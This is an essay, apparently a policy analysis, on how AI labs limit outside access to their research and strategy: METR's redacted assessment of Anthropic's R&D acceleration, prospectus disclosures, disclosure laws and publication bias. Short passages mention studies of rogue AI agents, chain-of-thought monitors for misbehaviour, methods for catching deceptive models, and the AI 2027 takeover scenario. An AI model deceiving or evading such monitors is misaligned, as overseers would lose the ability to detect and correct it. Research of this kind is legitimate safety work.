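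This helped the public, because without METR nobody outside would have known that the two versions differed in emphasis. Readers still can't repeat the calculation, since they don't have the figures METR used.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains METR's own estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair summary for a news story but omits the qualification about well-specified tasks.

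The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models produced 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

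Readers can assess this part of the argument, but it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but adding the unreleased models makes that explanation untenable. Outsiders can't use those models, so they have to trust Anthropic and METR for the scores.

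Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

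Anthropic's reason is good for some of this material. A rival could use a list of bottlenecks to decide where to spend its money, and detailed estimates of algorithmic progress might reveal which methods work. The reason is weaker for the forecasts, because a rival couldn't learn how to build a model from its predicted benchmark score and the range around it. The forecasts might have revealed Anthropic's product plans or affected its coming share sale, but the company didn't give those reasons.

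More readers might also have helped to interpret the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other scientists might therefore have reached different conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

An outsider could still use the conclusion to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, did this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She treated a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra estimated two to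 three times as fast.

Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimated, with great uncertainty, that it would take ten times the labour. This roughly matched informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. But her argument depends on AI causing most of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that it does.

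Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had chosen this division as one of the subjects of its September measurements, so readers must still rely on the company's own account of those figures. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor that depends on a company for access has some reason to soften its criticism, though METR criticised the August report plainly.

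Redactions don't always do this much damage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the danger of AI agents going rogue inside their companies. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of them removed anything important to the conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra thought that someone who carefully read METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident could interpret the incident about as well as she could. Research speed is harder to publish on, because evidence of how a lab became faster can help its rivals do the same.

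### The threshold in the prospectus

In a document for investors, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the important risks to its business, and each amended version is also public. Zinner compared three of these versions.

On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

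A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news.

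It is sensible to let expectations count toward the threshold, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. A threshold that requires proof may be met too late to affect anything. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development once the threshold is met, and to use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by both people and models. It wrote in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

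Readers can check the dates and wording of these statements, and securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason not to make them carelessly. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Forecasts of future models were also among the evidence it had redacted from METR's report five days earlier. The public therefore can't examine the reasoning behind a forecast important enough to trigger a safety policy.

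### Usage data for visiting researchers

Anthropic gave outsiders more control in a pilot programme in the spring of 2026. It let the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR design their own studies of how people use Claude. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation through Anthropic Insights, a tool the company's own teams use. The software then grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw only the categories and the share of conversations in each, and never read the conversations themselves. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

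The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, such as work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. METR's early results suggested that newer models save people more time.

Under the contract, Anthropic could review the studies only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. These terms are good as written, although a company could use the accuracy review to dispute an unwelcome result. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid explaining how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why.

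The privacy protections also made mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the visitors couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories in the real study. Nobody could read the conversations to check.

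Anthropic published the totals from each project, so other researchers can reanalyse them, but they can't run new analyses on the original conversations. The company found the pilot slow and expensive, and hadn't decided whether it could expand it. The pilot is still the best existing arrangement for questions about jobs and everyday use. It wouldn't help with a forecast of AI progress or a memo on what to do if rivals refuse to slow down, because customers' conversations don't contain the relevant information.

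### Exchange through the Frontier Model Forum

A lab may be willing to tell its competitors things it won't tell the public. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their systems, threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities.

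Sharing a result only with other labs suits information that would be dangerous to publish. If one lab finds a trick that gets around its safeguards, the others can test their own models before criminals hear about it. Lawyers and press officers may also be more willing to approve sharing an alarming result with a few companies than publishing it.

But the companies choose what to share, and they haven't published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether members have to report dangerous capabilities. Developers outside the Forum, including Chinese ones, don't get the information. Strategy is even harder to share, because competition authorities may suspect collusion if rivals discuss when to release products or how much to slow down.

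Cotra doubts that companies can rely on sharing evidence privately. She wrote that they had tried, but that it was very difficult for social and legal reasons. She said researchers at AI companies learn how their competitors work mainly from papers, system cards and risk reports, which usually lack the details needed to copy a safety method. Publishing more would help rival labs and outside scientists. The Forum is therefore useful for sharing the details of an attack, but a poor substitute for publishing an analysis of what governments or the industry should do.

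### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the main American law already in force. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they set thresholds, test models, protect them from theft and manage the risks of using them internally. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

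Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these reports or summaries through a records request.

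SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than an unexplained gap, but a trade secret is roughly any information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, which could include much of a lab's strategic thinking.

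New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Legislators amended the act to bring it closer to California's, and its grounds for redaction are broadly the same. The state will learn of incidents sooner than under California's deadline, but the public won't see much more of the analysis.

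Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles California's law, so companies will probably remove much the same material there. The important addition is a yearly independent audit from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. The legal mandate would remove one of METR's difficulties, because auditors wouldn't depend on companies inviting them back. But auditors mainly check whether a company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could still get a good result.

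The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI involves the most disclosure. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The model report and the framework both require strategy work. In the report, a company must justify its decision to go ahead and describe the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. In the framework, it must estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next risk tier and explain its assumptions.

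The public gets much less, because companies need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such summary, and it doesn't contain the estimates behind the company's risk tiers.

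### Why the laws seldom reach strategy

Legislators find it easier to require documents that they can define. An official can check whether a safety framework exists, and can use the date of an incident or model release to check whether the company published on time. Strategy memos have no such date to set a deadline, and a company could avoid a duty to publish them by discussing the subject in meetings and writing nothing down.

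The laws also focus on catastrophic or systemic risk. An economist's study of which jobs Claude or ChatGPT will replace doesn't describe a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 covers. A memo on whether to agree to a joint pause is about catastrophic risk, but it isn't a framework, a model assessment or an incident report, so none of the American duties clearly applies to it.

In the United States, the Constitution also makes it harder for the government to require companies to state opinions than to disclose plain facts about their products. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled platforms to express views on controversial subjects. A lab could make a similar argument against a duty to publish its views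 on when governments should slow AI development.

Securities law required Anthropic to disclose more because its test is whether investors need the information, and a forecast that could change how fast the company develops its products clearly meets that test. Anthropic had to disclose this business risk in its prospectus, for people deciding whether to buy shares, but it had no similar duty to tell legislators how long they might have to prepare.

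Legislators could go further and require a lab that sets a threshold to publish its current estimate of when it will reach that threshold, with a range and the main assumptions, without requiring it to release every memo. The EU already asks companies for something similar in private. The lab could still redact its methods, and an auditor with access to the full version could confirm that the published estimate matched the one its executives were using. In August 2026, such a rule would have required Anthropic to publish a number just below two, along with its staff's view that the true figure might be higher.

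## What outside researchers lose and how they work without it

If Anthropic had published that number in August, outsiders could have started testing it then. They were already trying to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research from the available evidence, including the company's count of merged code. Universities, nonprofits, government offices and independent writers all do this kind of strategy work. Secrecy leads some of them to repeat work or pick the wrong question, while others have to guess a figure that a lab has already measured. People who read only the published studies may end up too optimistic.

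### Repeated work and poorly chosen questions

Suppose a lab spends three months on a method for catching deceptive models, finds that it stops working on larger models, and never writes up the failure. A university team may then spend a year and most of a grant learning the same thing. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the only people who could notice are lab employees who read the university's paper and recognise their own result, and they may not be free to say so.

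Repeating earlier research can be useful. In August 2025 two METR researchers repeated a Google DeepMind study of whether software can detect a model's misbehavior by monitoring its reasoning. They found evidence that the monitoring also works on other companies' models, according to METR's *Notes*, a page of rough research updates. They could do this because DeepMind had published the original study. A team that unknowingly repeats an unpublished study can't compare its result with the first one, so it does the work of a replication but gets few of the benefits.

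Outsiders also choose their questions without knowing what the labs already believe. In July 2026, METR researchers disagreed about whether coding agents had doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's staff had privately estimated that AI might already have doubled the company's overall progress, which is a more important measure. Someone who knew that could have skipped the argument and worked on how governments should respond. A think tank might also design a joint pause around a condition that every lab has privately ruled out, and reviewers who didn't know this either would think the plan was sensible.

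Economists have the same problem. An economist who wants to study how ChatGPT affects career choices would like to know whether OpenAI has already started such a study, since this was one of the five subjects its global affairs team reportedly put aside.

### Forecasts built on guesses

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, studies whether AI could improve its own software faster and faster without extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines the complication that some improvements in training methods barely help in small training runs but help a lot in large ones. In his example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times as much computing power. Part of the past progress in methods may therefore have depended on training runs getting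 bigger, and that part would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

How much this complication matters depends on how labs measure their progress. If they use today's huge runs to compare today's methods with very old ones, they will overestimate how much research contributed. The error will be small if they measure every few months, because the runs will hardly have grown between measurements. Davidson guesses that labs do this, so he thinks the complication is minor. He warns that he made up all the numbers and asks AI companies to publish the real ones. A lab with good records could probably do so fairly quickly.

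Other outsiders run their own experiments on a scale they can afford. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on many combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs.

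This is a clever way to separate two things that usually improve together. But the labs' largest training runs use more than a million times as much computing power as Patel and Han's did. If Davidson is right that some methods help only at large scale, these experiments would miss much of those methods' value. The recipes also contain only published tricks, so the results can't show how much the labs gained from the ones they kept secret.

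Outsiders can sometimes see that progress has sped up without being able to tell why. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score on its index of public benchmarks rising almost twice as fast from April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist later split the scores by company and found that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025, by a similar amount. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

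METR thinks that AI's help with research caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The alternative explanation from nostalgebraist, that Anthropic was catching up on a technique, fits the public scores, and outsiders don't have the evidence that could refute it. The disagreement matters for policy because Anthropic's pace should settle at the new rate if it was catching up, but may keep rising if its models are speeding up the work on their successors.

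Outside researchers can at least reanalyze the same data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways. A single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. METR's estimate was 1.9 times.

### Friends at the labs

Some outsiders get inside information from people they know at the labs. News that spreads informally between labs also reaches the staff's housemates, old colleagues and friends at nonprofits. A researcher in San Francisco may hear about a failed training run months before it affects a product, but a professor in Warsaw probably won't.

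Information from a friend inside a lab is hard to use properly. The researcher can't cite it, because the friend may have broken a contract by sharing it, so readers see a confident forecast without the main reason for it. Nobody can check whether the friend misunderstood something or was talking about another team's work. Researchers who rely on these friends also have a reason to criticize the lab less.

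A lab could replace some of this gossip with formal access by letting outsiders read unpublished work under a confidentiality agreement. Many academics would refuse, because their careers depend on publishing. Those who accepted would choose better questions, but they might struggle to explain their choices to colleagues who hadn't signed.

### How selective publication skews the record

When a company publishes favourable studies more often than unfavourable ones, its published research can mislead even if every paper is accurate. Suppose its staff finish 20 studies of a product's effects on users, 12 favourable and 8 unfavourable. The company publishes 80% of the favourable studies and 25% of the unfavourable ones.

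| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Total | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished studies | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Share released | 80% | 25% | | |
| Published studies, on average | 9.6 | 2 | 11.6 | 83% |

About 83% of the company's published studies are favourable, compared with 60% of all the studies it finished. More research wouldn't correct this bias if the company kept releasing studies at the same rates. With 2,000 finished studies, the public would have a hundred times as many papers, but about 83% of them would still be favourable.

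A reader who knew the release rates could correct for them. The ratio of favourable to unfavourable published studies is 9.6 to 2, or 4.8 to 1. The company releases 80% of its favourable studies and 25% of its unfavourable ones, so a favourable study is 3.2 times as likely to be released. Dividing 4.8 by 3.2 gives a ratio of 1.5 to 1, which means 60% of all the studies, published and unpublished, are favourable.

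Without the rates, the reader has to guess. If she thinks the company is twice as likely to release a favourable study as an unfavourable one, she will estimate the true share at 71%. If she thinks it is five times as likely, she will estimate 49%. The same dozen papers are therefore consistent with a product that usually does well, one that does badly slightly more than half the time, or a very good product from an honest company that publishes everything.

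Independent studies reduce the error. If outsiders add ten studies and publish all of them, and the results match the true proportion of six favourable to four unfavourable, the favourable share of the combined record falls to 72%. But outsiders need data for those studies, and the company controls most of it.

The calculation also gives every unfavourable study the same weight. If the two that become public are the mildest of the eight, the record is more misleading than the percentages suggest.

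Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, discuss a paper by Facebook employees reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on interventions that failed, though the company has had years to try interventions. They think this was more likely the first intervention to give a good result than the first one Facebook tried, but they can't be sure without internal records.

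They also found that Meta's researchers used different standards for benefits and harms. One internal study of benefits to well-being counted a result as significant if the chance of luck producing one at least as strong was below 10%. Joint studies of possible harm to the 2020 election used a much stricter test. A 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform failed that test but would have passed the lenient one. The strict test is defensible because researchers who check many outcomes will find some effects by chance, but applying it mainly to harms is harder to defend.

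A company can also skew the research record by discouraging studies before they start. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including on children using virtual reality headsets. Release rates cover only completed studies, so even knowing them exactly wouldn't correct for studies that were never started.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from cases in tobacco, oil and technology, many of which came to light through leaks or lawsuits. They don't measure how often AI labs withhold results. The 80% and 25% in the example are invented, and nobody outside the labs has the real rates.

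### Counting the papers that do come out

Outsiders can count published papers, though. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from the public database OpenAlex and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They then used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. Many papers have authors at several institutions, so they divided the credit. For example, if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

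On that basis the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but other researchers cited the average company paper more than three times as often. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Much of the companies' work in this area was on alignment and on testing models, usually before release.

The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The search matched 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities. They published 6 on behavioural risks, including flattery and addictive design, while universities published 16.

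Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to companies' commercial incentive not to publicise problems that could lead to lawsuits. That may be right, but a difference between 4% and 6% is weak evidence for it. Universities have much less to lose by studying these risks and mostly neglected them too, perhaps because they can't see how people use the products. The keyword search would also have missed some relevant work. A paper about people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot wouldn't count as behavioural unless its title or abstract used a word such as "addictive" or "persuasion". The researchers also left out system cards, where labs often report tests for these risks.

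The study can't directly show anything about unpublished work. Six company papers on behavioural risks could mean the companies did six studies or sixty. Strauss and colleagues noticed that published research declined somewhat between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, and suggested that DeepMind might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. But DeepMind was also moving people to Gemini in those years, and those people may have written fewer papers.

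*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts AI safety papers accepted at academic conferences and finds that they rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Outsiders therefore have far more public safety research to read than they did a few years ago, but the most important papers may still be missing.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks the words used in OpenAI's papers and web articles from 2015 to 2025. In the papers, policy was prominent in the late 2010s, safety and risk by the early 2020s, and alignment later. This could reflect what OpenAI's staff studied or what reviewers approved. The former policy researcher's statement that publishing had become harder would suggest that review explains at least part of the change, but the keyword counts are consistent with both explanations.

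*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the papers that acknowledged industry funding were highly cited, compared with 2% of those that acknowledged no funding. If researchers cite company-funded papers this often, a skew in what companies release will spread into other people's work. However, the data end in 2022, before the labs became much more secretive.

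### Published plans, essays and filings

Labs do publish some of their strategy. In April 2025 Google DeepMind released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper on how it might prevent severe harm from AGI. The Financial Times reported on DeepMind's stricter publication rules that same month, so the rules evidently allowed a long safety paper.

The paper separates four sources of harm: people misusing AI, AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, honest mistakes, and structural problems that arise when many people and systems interact and nobody in particular is at fault. It concentrates on the first two. It describes the arrival of very powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and sets out the assumptions behind its plan. One is that AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research. An outsider can work out which safeguards would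 fail if that assumption is wrong. For instance, tests that work on today's models would give much less warning of a sudden jump in capability.

This is very useful to other safety researchers, but less useful to someone who wants to know what Google would do if a rival raced ahead, or what evidence would persuade it to stop training. A technical plan doesn't have to answer those questions, and the answers would be much more awkward for Google to publish.

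Executives' essays sometimes come closer to revealing a lab's unpublished thinking. In October 2024, Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, a forecast that a junior employee might have needed several approvals to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on how capable their models may become until they can understand and monitor them better. Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses the advantages and drawbacks of Pachocki's measure.

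*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic had two worries about limiting pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they might use the delay to find better training methods. One would expect to find this kind of argument in an internal strategy memo, but two rival labs debated it publicly. Still, executives write when it suits the company and don't have to mention colleagues who disagree.

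Companies can be more candid in filings with the securities regulator. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. How useful these filings are depends on how much the company needs public investors. Google DeepMind is one part of a much larger listed group, so a development that would substantially change a smaller lab's prospectus might get one sentence or no mention in Google's accounts.

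### AI 2027

Former employees can do strategy work elsewhere without publication review, though they must still protect their former employer's secrets. The best-known result is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a year after he left OpenAI. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models take over coding in early 2027 and then speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The scenario has one ending in which the company keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which it slows down and keeps control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

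AI 2027, a scenario forecast written without access to a lab's internal measurements, extends public trends and draws on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It estimates the numbers that couldn't be looked up. For example, it supposes that by early 2026 AI assistants would make progress on algorithms 50% faster at OpenBrain, its fictional AI lab.

Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI must have helped with some of this, such as how executives behave when they are worried about a rival. But his knowledge of its models was a year old, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model since he left.

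The authors published their calculations along with the story, so critics could test them. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the timelines model in detail, showing that one of its growth curves reached superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of how capable the models were at the start. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model with eight parameters, based on a later one by the same group. It predicted that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032.

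Outsiders rarely get to check a lab's internal forecast for flaws. An employee with better data might well have produced a more accurate timeline than Kokotajlo's, but if its curve had the same flaw, only a few colleagues could have noticed.

### METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders their first record of how well its base models predict text. Base models have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

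The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), with Tom Cunningham, formerly of OpenAI's economics team, as the third contributor. It plotted the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen material from OpenAI's codebase, and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is normal, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and was now falling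 by about 14%.

The figure of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range runs from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, adds that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of material and, partway through the series, changed how it divides text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible.

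The cause is even less certain. Pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that people who followed the industry could already explain most of the bend. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human research and used computing power it hadn't been able to use before, the loss would fall sharply for a while without any help from AI. gw didn't claim this was definitely true, but thought METR should have included it as the default explanation.

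That is a fair complaint, and it would make a large difference to a forecast, because a company can use up a backlog only once. OpenAI could help outsiders decide between the explanations by showing how much of the improvement came from bigger runs, how much came from better methods, and who or what discovered those methods.

Loss also fails to measure a lot of what makes a model capable. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company's products had improved enormously.

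METR also tests public models itself. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence of fast progress in the abilities needed for AI research and warned that those abilities were getting harder to measure. But neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's shows a bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use extra text to work through a problem, so benchmark scores could rise while the loss stays flat.

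OpenAI's release prompted Kaplan to publish Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and he wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data. METR thought Anthropic's loss had also been falling faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test material, so nobody can put their curves on one scale. Even so, within two weeks outsiders went from having no such data to comparing trends at two labs and arguing about what caused them.

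### Whether outsiders miss much

These examples could support the view that outsiders miss rather little. They have thousands of papers to read, they can test released models, and news from the labs spreads. gw needed only a public remark and some industry reporting to propose a reasonable alternative to METR's reading of OpenAI's chart.

But gw was explaining a chart that OpenAI had just released. Before 22 November, well-informed people believed that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but they couldn't say by how much or when it recovered. Some facts also spread more easily by rumour than others. Engineers gossip about a failed training run or a clever method, but they have less reason to pass on a careful study of how ChatGPT affects rural users.

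A better argument is that outsiders think more clearly because they own no shares in the lab, their managers don't need the model to launch, and they aren't surrounded by people who all expect AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo's own record offers some support. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote it without internal data, more than a year before ChatGPT. But he is only one forecaster, and people remember the forecasts that came true.

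People with inside information can still disagree, as METR found during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. An outsider who knows the public evidence well might be able to judge the pace of progress nearly as well as an insider.

Independence is a good reason to have outsiders analyse the evidence, but not to withhold it from them. METR was just as independent after it read Anthropic's private risk report, and it could tell the public that the published version understated the acceleration only after reading the private one.

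How much outside researchers miss depends on the subject. They can measure what a released model does, and benchmark scores gave them a decent idea of how fast models were improving. But they can't tell from those scores why progress sped up, what a lab expects from its next model, or what it would do if its rivals refused to slow down. To study how chatbots affect their users, they depend heavily on the companies' records, and this is the subject on which companies have the most commercial reason to be selective about what they share.
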